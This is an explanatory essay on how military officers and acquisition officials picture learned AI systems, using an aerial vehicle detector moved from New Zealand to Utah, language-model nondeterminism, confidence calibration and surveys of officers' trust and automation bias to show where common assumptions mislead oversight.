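# How Military Leaders Understand Machine Learning, and the Oversight Errors That Follow

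## What is a learned system, and who in the military has to judge one?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers fit a mathematical model to a large body of data, then use it on cases that were not in the data, for example to mark vehicles in a drone photograph or draft a paragraph of an operations plan. A learned system is one whose behavior comes mainly from such a model rather than from rules that engineers wrote. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists deployed examples from the armed forces of the United States, Israel, Russia and Ukraine, among others, ranging from platforms that help staffs choose targets to drones that find targets on their own.

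Most of the people who order, buy, approve and command these systems are officers and civil servants, not machine-learning specialists. Their jobs require them to predict how a system will act in places where nobody has tried it, and any such prediction depends on how they picture the system. It is easy to picture it as ordinary software or as a kind of person, because everyone has long experience of both.

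### A vehicle detector, from New Zealand to Utah

A detector that finds vehicles in aerial images is about as simple as a militarily useful learned system gets, and it is a realistic example. The Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) is buying image-analysis software for reconnaissance units, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Army Research Laboratory funded an unusually clear public account of how such a detector behaves when it is moved to a new location.

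For that study, *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) hand-marked the small vehicles in aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand. They cut the photographs into squares, each showing an area of ground about 14 meters on a side, and got about 1.45 million training images. Fewer than 20,000 of these contained a vehicle.

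A detector is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of them. The training program runs an image through the formula, compares the output with the marks that people made, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the engineers are satisfied and freeze the parameters. The frozen formula is the trained model. Nobody has written a rule into it such as "a vehicle has a windshield", and the individual parameters seldom have a meaning that an engineer could identify. Given a new image, the model returns a set of locations, each with a confidence score that may not match how often such detections are correct. The user picks a minimum score, and raising it reduces the share of false detections but causes the system to miss more real cars.

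A model can do well on its training images just by learning their quirks, so engineers test it on images they held back. Fang and colleagues reserved one of nine photographed areas of Selwyn for the test set and took the training and validation images from the other eight. Developers use the validation set to tune the model while they build it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, calls for an independent test set that the developers never see and that includes some examples deliberately unlike the training data.

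The researchers built a matching collection of images in Utah, at the same resolution and image size, and ran four detector designs on it. They scored each design by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles and mislabels fewer other things as vehicles. A detection counted as correct if it fell within about 1.5 meters of the vehicle's center. When trained on the New Zealand images, the four designs scored between 53.1 and 63.2 in Utah. The same designs trained on Utah images scored at least 25.7% higher. Both groups were tested on the same Utah images, so the gap comes from what the detectors had trained on, not from Utah being a harder place to spot a car. The New Zealand images, from Selwyn, show mostly urban vehicles on an orderly road network, while the Utah images show sand, rock and many off-road vehicles.

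Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Geography and weather can both cause it. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) simulates aerial scenes under different weather conditions to study the effect of weather in isolation. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) still lists loss of accuracy under geographic shift among the weaknesses of modern detectors.

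More training data is not a dependable remedy. Fang and colleagues also trained the four designs on DOTA, a public collection of aerial images with about twice as many marked vehicles as Selwyn had. One design's score in Utah rose from 62.9 to 71.4, but the other three designs got worse.

Retraining worked better. Retraining a model means training it further or anew, usually on new data, to change its behavior. The researchers' labels for Utah recorded whether an image contained a vehicle but not where it was, and they used an image generator to produce artificial Utah scenes with vehicle locations attached. All four detector designs improved when trained on those scenes, and the best reached 75.4. But a retrained detector has new parameters, which makes it a different model even though the product name is the same, so the old test score does not apply to it.

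### Language models, decision aids and weapons

Much of what officers now hear about AI concerns large language models, which train on enormous collections of documents and produce text. A planning staff might use one to summarize intelligence or sketch courses of action. These models are learned systems too, but learning to judge detectors teaches an officer rather little about judging a planning assistant. The detector has one task, and someone can check each answer by finding out whether the vehicle was there. A proposed course of action has no known correct answer to compare it with. People also use language models for jobs that nobody trained them to do, so a tester has to find out which tasks a model is reliable for at all, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out. The department left generative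 AI out of its December 2024 operational-test manual until test procedures matured.

Military systems also differ in how their output is used. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to approve. Militaries have had these since the 1970s, at first as hand-built decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). An autonomous weapon needs no such approval. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, covers any weapon that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets with no further human action. The vehicle detector could be part of either. It supports a decision if its marks go to an analyst's screen, and it is part of an autonomous weapon if it is in a munition that dives on whatever it marks. An analyst who notices a false detection loses a few seconds, but in the munition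 the same error causes a strike.

Autonomy does not require learning, either. The Israeli Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that loiters and then homes in on radar emissions, picks its targets with simple tracking functions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard weapons of that generation as predictable. Public debate tends to blur these distinctions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that even narrower terms, such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", are routinely conflated, and that the confusion can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment.

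### Who has to predict what

Many people handle a military system before anyone uses it in operations, and each of them needs to predict how it will perform. This section follows the American process, with the vehicle detector as the system being bought.

The process begins when a requirements officer writes down what the force needs, for instance that the detector must find nine vehicles in ten. To write that requirement well, the officer has to foresee where the detector will fly and what it will look at, because the same model can find nine in ten over Selwyn but fewer over Utah. Under its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the Department of War is eliminating the joint process that used to vet such documents and giving a new kind of official, the portfolio acquisition executive, wider authority over requirements, money and purchasing for a whole family of systems.

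The program manager and a contracting officer then negotiate a contract with a vendor. They must guess what the government will want to do with the detector years later, including whether it will need the training images, whether it will need to retrain the model, and who will pay for the retraining. The Department of Defense makes the program manager responsible for getting testers access to the training data and for planning how to update the model as missions change.

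Developmental testing runs alongside the engineering and looks for faults while they are still cheap to fix. The government test team cannot try every condition, so it has to work out which untried ones are likely to break the detector. In operational testing, a separate test agency has real users try the finished system in realistic conditions to find out whether the unit can do its job with it. A good result in developmental testing does not guarantee a good one in operational testing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a system may not track its operational performance. For example, a detector could gain a few points of average precision and still overwhelm an analyst with false alarms at a critical moment. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees operational testing for programs on its list, though under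 the new strategy oversight of most programs returns to the services.

A senior official decides whether to approve the detector but rarely sees it at work. The official reads a summary of the tests and must predict whether the results will hold for the system that units receive, and for how long. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires a senior review of certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

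After a system is fielded, the forecasts get narrower and more urgent. A commander has to judge whether a detector that did well on a test range will work in the local terrain and season, and an operator has to judge whether to trust a detection it marks on the screen. The Pentagon takes the operator's judgment seriously, at least on paper. Its testers must assess how well a user can predict and interpret what the system does, including as it leaves the conditions it was built for.

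When the vendor delivers an update, much of the sequence starts again. The program manager has to decide whether the new version needs more testing, which means predicting whether a detector retrained for Utah still works in Selwyn. For this reason, the Department of Defense advises programs to keep the test teams and equipment they would once have given up after fielding. Officials from Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance does not fit AI.

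Recent acquisition reforms make any one person's misjudgment more consequential. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth, announcing the reforms in November 2025, said authority would run directly from the program manager to the portfolio acquisition executive. That executive will also directly supervise contracting and testing staff. If the executive misunderstands learned systems, fewer people outside that chain can object.

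### The software assumption and the humanlike assumption

A mental model is the working picture a person uses to predict what a system will do and when it will fail. It is good enough if it leads to correct predictions in the situations where the person has to make decisions, even if it is inaccurate in detail. Most drivers have a hazy idea of how an engine works and still know that a fully loaded car will struggle on a steep hill.

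The software assumption is the belief that a learned system, like ordinary software, does what its specification says and does not change after it passes its tests. There are good reasons to hold it. A trained model is software, stored in files and run on ordinary computers, and its parameters stay the same unless someone retrains it. Some systems called AI do run on hand-written rules, and the Department of Defense tells its testers to treat that kind as "just software." The assumption also encourages good habits, such as writing down requirements, using version control and checking the vendor's claims.

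A test score describes how a model performs on a particular set of pictures. The vehicle detector met its requirement on the held-back Selwyn images, but that does not mean it will do so in Utah, even though not one number in its file has changed. Evidence from Fang and colleagues suggests that it would fall well short of what the same design can do with local training, with no crash or error message to alert anyone.

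The humanlike assumption is the belief that a learned system understands, generalizes and errs as a person would. Like the software assumption, it is more reasonable than it may look. People are practiced at judging each other from little evidence, and a supervisor usually knows what to expect from a new analyst after a few days. The detector learned from examples that people labeled and does work that analysts used to do, so a supervisor might well expect it to make the kinds of mistakes an analyst would. Thinking of it as a colleague also guards against the complacency of the software assumption, because people know that a colleague can be wrong and needs time to adjust to an unfamiliar place.

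Suppose, then, that a vendor offers a cheaper vehicle detector, trained on millions of ordinary photographs taken at ground level. A leader who assumes the detector is humanlike will expect it to work from the air, because anybody who knows what a car is can recognize one from above. In practice such detectors do badly. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade's research, reports that two standard designs performed 30% and 50% worse on aerial collections than on ground-level ones. Some of that loss may occur because objects seen from high up are tiny, which would make them hard for a person to recognize too. But *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) also points to a cause that doesn't affect human observers, which is that models trained on ground-level images come to rely on features such as wheels, which are invisible from directly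 overhead. When the researchers cut the list of possible object categories from 80 to about three, performance rose fifteenfold, which suggests that the model they tested could often pick out an object but not name it. A supervisor who pictured the model as a junior analyst would not have thought to check for that.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the general pattern brittleness, a rapid decline in performance outside the training data. Variations "a human would expect to be irrelevant" can cause it. One officer can make both mistakes about the same detector, writing its contract as if for a piece of software and then briefing its operators as if a new analyst had joined the unit.

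## How does a learned system differ from ordinary software and from a person?

Defense organizations used to validating conventional software may be unprepared for AI, but determinism has rather little to do with the reason. People often explain the difference by saying that ordinary software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, whereas a learned system is probabilistic. *Characterizing machine learning process* (2018) draws the contrast in almost those words. It also appears in official writing. Several of the contributors to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. In that paper, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues give the warning about unprepared organizations, and describe the software those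 organizations are used to validating as "deterministic, conventional software systems".

### The missing specification

A trained detector is a fixed formula. Given the same image twice, on the same machine and run in the same way, it will normally return the same locations with the same scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, confirmed this for language models. They ran each text through the model twice on its own, and the predicted words never changed. Many models are called "probabilistic" because they output a probability, or a score that looks like one, but a detector that gives a truck 0.62 today will give it 0.62 tomorrow if the image is the same. Ordinary programs can vary from run to run, for example when two parallel processes finish in a different order.

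A learned system has no specification that settles what the output should be for every input. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) contrast this with tax software in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*. Given a person's income and deductions, a computed return is either right or wrong, and one wrong return is a bug even if the program handles everyone else correctly. Users of a vehicle detector, however, expect some errors and ask whether the rate is tolerable. Engineers use machine learning largely for tasks like vehicle detection, where they cannot write down the rule.

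*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) poses the problem for cars as a question: "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A specification for recognizing vehicles would have to settle whether a burned-out hull, a trailer with no truck, or a car under camouflage netting counts. A requirement to find nine vehicles in ten does not answer these questions, because it describes an average over some set of images. A detector could meet it and still miss every example of one rare type of vehicle.

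The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats a dataset as part of the specification and therefore requires it to be correct, complete and representative. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* argues that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it covers only the cases in it, while a specification covers a potentially infinite range. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a dataset can specify what is wanted in some cases and not in others. A developer can learn a good deal from the Selwyn photographs about what the government wants over Selwyn. But the photographs don't show Utah's sand and rock, so the detector's behavior there depends on whatever formula happened to fit the New Zealand pictures.

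The contrast with ordinary software is easy to exaggerate. Kästner and colleagues concede that most real specifications are informal or partial, and that some programs have no written specification. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who had resigned from an advisory panel of the Reagan administration's missile-defense program. In 1985 Parnas argued that nobody could write precise requirements for the program's battle-management software, because the enemy could change its weapons and decoys on the day of the attack. He was talking about handwritten code, so for the hardest military problems the difference between learned and ordinary software is one of degree.

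The difference is still large in practice. When a dispute arises over an ordinary component, engineers can usually work out what it was supposed to do and who is at fault. If a fire-control program is built on an assumption about how enemy missiles fly, a programmer can find that assumption in the code and change it. Anything comparable that a detector has learned about vehicles is spread across millions of parameters.

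### Where outputs do vary

Language models are the main exception to the rule that the same input gives the same output. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program around it usually chooses one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Engineers add this randomness, called sampling, on purpose, and can switch it off by setting a control called temperature to zero, which makes the program always choose the most probable token.

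A language model may give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". Both are correct, and no specification determines which one the model should have produced.

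The cause is rounding. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip does its additions. A busy server therefore computes slightly different probabilities from a quiet one. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one ranks first, and the text then continues from a different word. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers came out identical, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

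Very few individual predictions change in this way, but a long answer contains many predictions. On one small model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed 0.19% of predicted tokens, all of them near-ties. Yet when small models wrote out solutions to math problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between processing alone and processing in a batch of 32. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports negligible variation for tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1 and significant variation for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A one-word classification is therefore less likely to change than a five-page draft plan.

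A model's test score can change with the hardware and batch size used to run it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models on the same questions under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a hard mathematics contest varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with about one point on a larger set of math problems. Using higher numerical precision removed nearly all of the variation, but it takes more computing power and memory.

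A tester can also miss the effect by luck. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's comparisons, batching disturbed more than half of the model's calculations on 256-token texts but none on 512-token texts.

This variation matters to a staff that has to reconstruct why a system recommended something. Engineers know how to fix it, though the fixes are somewhat expensive. Fixing it doesn't supply the missing specification, and a model that always gives the same answer can still be wrong every time.

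### Why engineers cannot patch one line

When a tax program miscalculates a deduction, a programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it and can usually work out what else the correction affects. If the vehicle detector misses cars parked under trees, there is no faulty line to correct. The engineers can add pictures of cars under trees and retrain, but training adjusts parameters that the detector also uses for every other scene. They can lower the minimum score, but that will produce more false detections everywhere. Or they can add hand-written rules around the model, but those will cover only the situations they thought of.

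Changes to the training data can have odd effects. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing mentions models that find giraffes in pictures without any, because the training set had too many giraffes and too few pictures without them. Improvements can also have side effects. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty retrained models to make near-ties rarer, which cut the number of changed tokens by 35% but also lowered accuracy on the math problems by 1.3 to 2.9 points. An earlier version of the same fix had produced more near-ties.

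Small changes to an input can matter for a related reason. Training constrains a model's output close to the examples but much less in the gaps between them, so two images that look alike to a person may get quite different results. The guidebook warns that extreme errors are "not unusual", especially for inputs far from the bulk of the data. Ordinary software can also change its output abruptly, for instance at a $10,000 cutoff in the tax code, but someone chose that cutoff and wrote it down. Kapusta and colleagues note that typically no formal theory guarantees how a learned model will behave.

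The problem gets worse when engineers connect several models. Kästner and colleagues describe a system that captions photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, a second turns the list into 500 possible sentences, and a third picks the sentence that fits best. For a picture of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the system produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the picture had no computer. When researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the caption got worse, because it now included a person who was not in the picture. Kästner and colleagues guess that the model that writes the sentences rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a teddy bear in glasses.

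In another picture, all three models contributed to a bad caption, and it was hard to say which one to fix first. A military system may well have more parts; one version of Baidu's self-driving software contained 18 models. If a vendor supplies a better vehicle detector to a targeting aid, the aid's recommendations could get worse, because the models that rank the detections may have adapted to the old detector's mistakes. Conventional components can also conflict, as telephone engineers learned when call waiting and call forwarding both applied to the same incoming call. But engineers can write down what each conventional feature should do and agree on which takes priority.

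### Different mistakes from a person's

A person who can pick out camouflaged vehicles in an aerial photograph can also count the fields in it, so a supervisor would not think to check. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) argues that a supervisor cannot infer one ability from another in this way when dealing with a learned system. The paper is mainly for readers without technical training, particularly those in the military.

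They start from the fact that a trained model returns the most likely output given its training examples, even for an input unlike any of them. On this account, the model learns to produce plausible answers, which are often but not always true. A system may therefore do better than people on average, but its remaining errors come from a different process and occur in different places, and some will look stupid to a person.

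Their main example is a riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because the boy is his son. The riddle states that the surgeon is the boy's father, but when asked how the two were related, a reasoning model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the right answer to a similar riddle that is common on the web, and the model's output followed the familiar version instead of the actual wording. They also imagine a targeting aid that ranks a site highly because it resembles hostile sites from earlier wars, when the same pattern now belongs to a civilian supply operation. An officer who knew the area might see the mistake at once.

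One wrong answer from one model is weak evidence, and developers can train the error away once a riddle becomes famous. Systematic comparisons with people are a better test of whether the argument holds for the strongest models of late 2026. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about pictures and short videos that any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People got 93.1% right, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%.

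*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly older models on tasks that require looking back and forth across an image, such as counting separate patches of grassland in what looks like an aerial photograph. Claude Fable 5, which then led most reasoning and coding rankings, solved 3.5% of the 85 items. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. Agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code solved 24.7% to 50.6%, but often failed to catch the code's mistakes.

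A learned system's skill is uneven even within vision. In *MarrBench* (2026), a comparison of ten models on classic image-analysis tasks, Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.3 out of 100 at marking the blocks of text on a page. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 18.0 on that task but led in several other categories. All ten models scored lower on real photographs than on computer-generated images. A good result on one task is weak evidence of how well a model will do on a similar one, and the ranking of models can reverse between the two.

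The practical part of the argument still holds, but the explanation behind it has weaker support. GPT-6 Astra did better on questions about cause and sequence than in any other category, yet these should be the hardest questions for models if their main problem is that they pick up statistical patterns and miss causes. Guo and colleagues attribute 53% of the failures they examined to perception, such as missing a decisive detail or misidentifying an object. People make mistakes like that too, though far less often on these questions. The comparison favors people somewhat, because the researchers kept only questions on which their human reviewers agreed unanimously.

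The scores are also rising quickly. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% on the same questions. A memorized list of things AI cannot do will soon be out of date, so an officer would do better to ask for results on the particular task.

Guo and colleagues also found that, on questions that five or more models got wrong, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. A second model is therefore a weaker check on the first than people usually expect a second opinion to be. Human analysts share blind spots too, but a commander who gets the same answer from three models should not count it as three independent confirmations.

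### What a confidence score means

People have some sense of when they might be wrong. Participants in the Sixth Sense study said they were unsure about 63 of the 522 questions, and they got 85.7% of those right, compared with 94.1% of the rest. The nearest equivalent in many learned systems is the confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct. Engineers can measure and improve calibration, as Stadelmann and colleagues acknowledge, so their claim that AI systems report any result with "optimistic confidence" is too sweeping. But a score calibrated for one collection of cases may not be calibrated for another.

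War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* imagines a soldier whose small drone reports three men a kilometer away with a 59% chance of being hostile. Some soldiers would read that as a coin toss and others as a near certainty. The article interprets it to mean that such a group would be hostile 59 times in 100. That is correct if the probability is calibrated, which depends on how common hostile groups are in the soldier's area.

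Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile. It catches 90% of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. That produces 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the 585 alarms are right. A commander who has heard that the detector "catches 90%" may easily assume that nine alarms in ten are real.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether this detector is useful. It classifies about 95% of the objects correctly, but a device that never raised an alarm would be correct on about 99%. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which is almost always right but useless. It recommends looking at recall and precision as well. Recall is the share of hostile objects that the system finds, here 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 15%.

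Precision depends heavily on how many hostile objects there are. The detector has the same 90% and 5% rates in every row below.

| Hostile objects among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

A developer who tests on a collection that is half hostile will see the results in the first row, but a unit patrolling a mostly civilian district may get those in the last. Raising the minimum score reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more hostile objects. If a stricter setting cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% but caught only 70 of the 100 hostile objects, about 59% of the alarms would be right, and the detector would miss 30 hostile objects instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on the mission. A human lookout with the same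 error rates would raise the same proportion of false alarms, but no lookout examines 10,000 objects in an afternoon.

The soldier's 59% could have the same problem. Suppose the developers calibrated the score in an area where one group in ten was hostile, so that 59 of every 100 groups scoring 59% were hostile and 41 were not. Now the platoon moves to an area where one group in a hundred is hostile. The ratio of hostile to harmless groups is 11 times lower there. If both kinds look the same as before, then for every 41 harmless groups with that score there would be about five hostile ones. The chance that a group with that score is hostile would be about 12%, but the tablet will keep showing 59% unless someone recalibrates the system for the new area.

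## What do officers believe about AI, and how well has it been measured?

Researchers who study officers and AI have mostly asked about trust, which is an attitude and may not match behavior. A platoon leader can distrust a vehicle detector and still act on every mark it makes because she is busy and has no better information. Reliance is whether she follows the detector's advice, and researchers measure it by watching people choose. Her mental model is what she would use to predict, for example, that a detector trained on images of Selwyn would miss more cars in Utah. An officer can trust a system, follow it and get good results for months without being able to predict when it will fail.

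People who write requirements or approve systems depend mainly on their mental models of AI, because they make their decisions long before the system gives any advice to follow. Researchers have measured these mental models the least.

### What war-college officers say they trust

The most detailed data on senior officers' attitudes toward AI come from an October 2023 survey by Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College. The survey covered officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where the services will find their future generals and admirals. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 high-quality responses and describes them as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach rather than a cross-section of the force.

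Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control a human kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. After each description, the officer rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature alone changes the rating.

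Lushenko (2026) gives the full results in *AI, trust, and the war room*, with trust ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for systems with maximum precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. It was 0.68 when a human shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths mattered most, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest. Officers also trusted internationally regulated systems more than unregulated ones, but it made no detectable difference whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology.

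Lushenko concludes that officers are skeptical of working with AI, but the averages in the article support a milder conclusion. Nearly all of them lie between 0.58 and 0.70, above the middle of the scale. Only the descriptions with the most civilian deaths averaged below the middle, at 0.47. On this evidence, officers are willing to trust an accurate, supervised system that kills few civilians. The article presents its findings as being about strategic decisions, but the technology it describes, used by the Army in a large war, sounds more like a battlefield system.

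The description of each system also told officers how precise it was and how many people it had killed, which they would not know in practice. An official who approves a real detector has only a summary of tests. The ratings therefore measure how officers weigh a system's performance once they know it, but not whether they could have predicted it.

In a written comment, one officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems with no accountable human. Precision and accuracy are different measures. The detector in the earlier example classified about 95% of objects correctly (its accuracy), but only 15% of its alarms were right (its precision). One comment is little evidence about officers in general, but a follow-up question would have revealed more about this officer's mental model than the nine trust ratings did.

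In a separate survey at the two colleges that month, Lushenko varied whether AI handled tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine supervised. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports that trust fell furthest, by 18.8% relative to a baseline group, when a machine supervised strategic decisions. For tactical decisions under machine supervision, officers supported adopting the technology more than they trusted it. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko suggested that this is because senior officers have learned to go along with top military leaders, who describe AI as game-changing. The survey did not test that explanation. The gap still matters for procurement because troops receive the systems that officials approve, even when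 those officials distrust them.

Lushenko then gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed the most to the mission.

### Who follows a machine's wrong advice?

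Reliance is harder to study, because researchers have to give people a task and some advice and watch what they do. They look for two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice despite good reason to take it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an adversary's by comparing features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more planes, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a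 human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing them, and whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because a little knowledge makes people overconfident. They combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index had an estimated 20% chance of switching answers after AI advice, compared with 25% in the middle and 16% at the top.

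The curve has the predicted shape, but it is a weak basis for policy. Three quarters of the scores were below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86, so the drop at the high end is based on few people. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching was also not always an error, since the advice was often right. A more useful result is that, among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that improved the answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is some evidence that people who know more about AI are better at telling good advice from bad. But the study did not assign AI knowledge at random, and people who know more about AI may differ from others in many ways.

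None of this involved officers. A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), suggests that military personnel do the identification task differently from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier seen no reason to expect a difference, and so argued that the public was a reasonable substitute. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory international relations course, 236 completed it, for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets identified 77% of the practice planes correctly, against 52% for the comparison group.

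The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the AI's advice. In these rounds, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. As a share of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, the rates were 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

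The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that cadets are no better at accepting good advice. Both figures are probably too high, because they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. The paper describes the count as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, and reports 516 such trials for cadets. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, about 44% of them with AI advice, which makes about 519 rounds with AI advice of any kind. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

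The same problem can't explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often. They were more accurate to begin with, so wrong AI advice would have contradicted them more often and given them more chances to follow it.

It is less clear why they did better. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training. Kahn and colleagues also favor that explanation but concede that they cannot prove it, since they had no group of untrained cadets for comparison. The cadets might also have done better because the public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, or because West Point selects its students. The paper's regression also casts some doubt on AI training as the explanation. Once the researchers accounted for being at West Point, people with more AI background were not detectably less likely to follow wrong advice. However,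 the regression tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier experiment.

Cadets switched answers more often when the adviser was described as tested (8.5% of cases) than when its testing was still under way (4.6%), while it made little difference whether the adviser was human. (The paper gives the cadets' overall switching rate as 6.5% in one place and 14% in another, so the ratio between the two rates is more reliable than the rates themselves.) Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as justified confidence, and it is sensible to prefer a tested system. But cadets would make the same choices if they held the software assumption, that a system which passed its tests will go on working. In this experiment the label gave no information about whether the advice was right, because the researchers had randomized the correctness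 of the advice separately.

### Nobody asked officers to predict a failure

None of these studies measured the mental models that matter for buying and approving systems. The closest measure was a quiz of two general questions about AI, which 14% of the West Point cadets answered correctly.

| Study | Participants | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lushenko, nine features of AI | Nearly 100 war-college officers | Attitude |
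| Lushenko, level of decision and type of oversight | War-college officers | Attitude |
| Lushenko, cadet survey | Nearly 500 officer-training cadets | Attitude |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 members of the public | Reliance, with some questions on attitude |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public | Reliance, with some questions on attitude |

None of these studies measured the mental models of generals, admirals or senior acquisition officials. The war-college officers may hold such posts in ten years. So any claim that today's leaders think of AI as ordinary software, or as a kind of person, has to be based on what they have written, bought and approved.

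A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could show officers the vehicle detector's scores over Selwyn, describe the terrain in Utah, and ask them to predict how well it will do there and what it will miss. They could then compare the predictions with the actual scores. The same officers could also predict the performance of a human analyst who had moved from Selwyn to Utah, which would show whether they expect people and models to fail in the same places.

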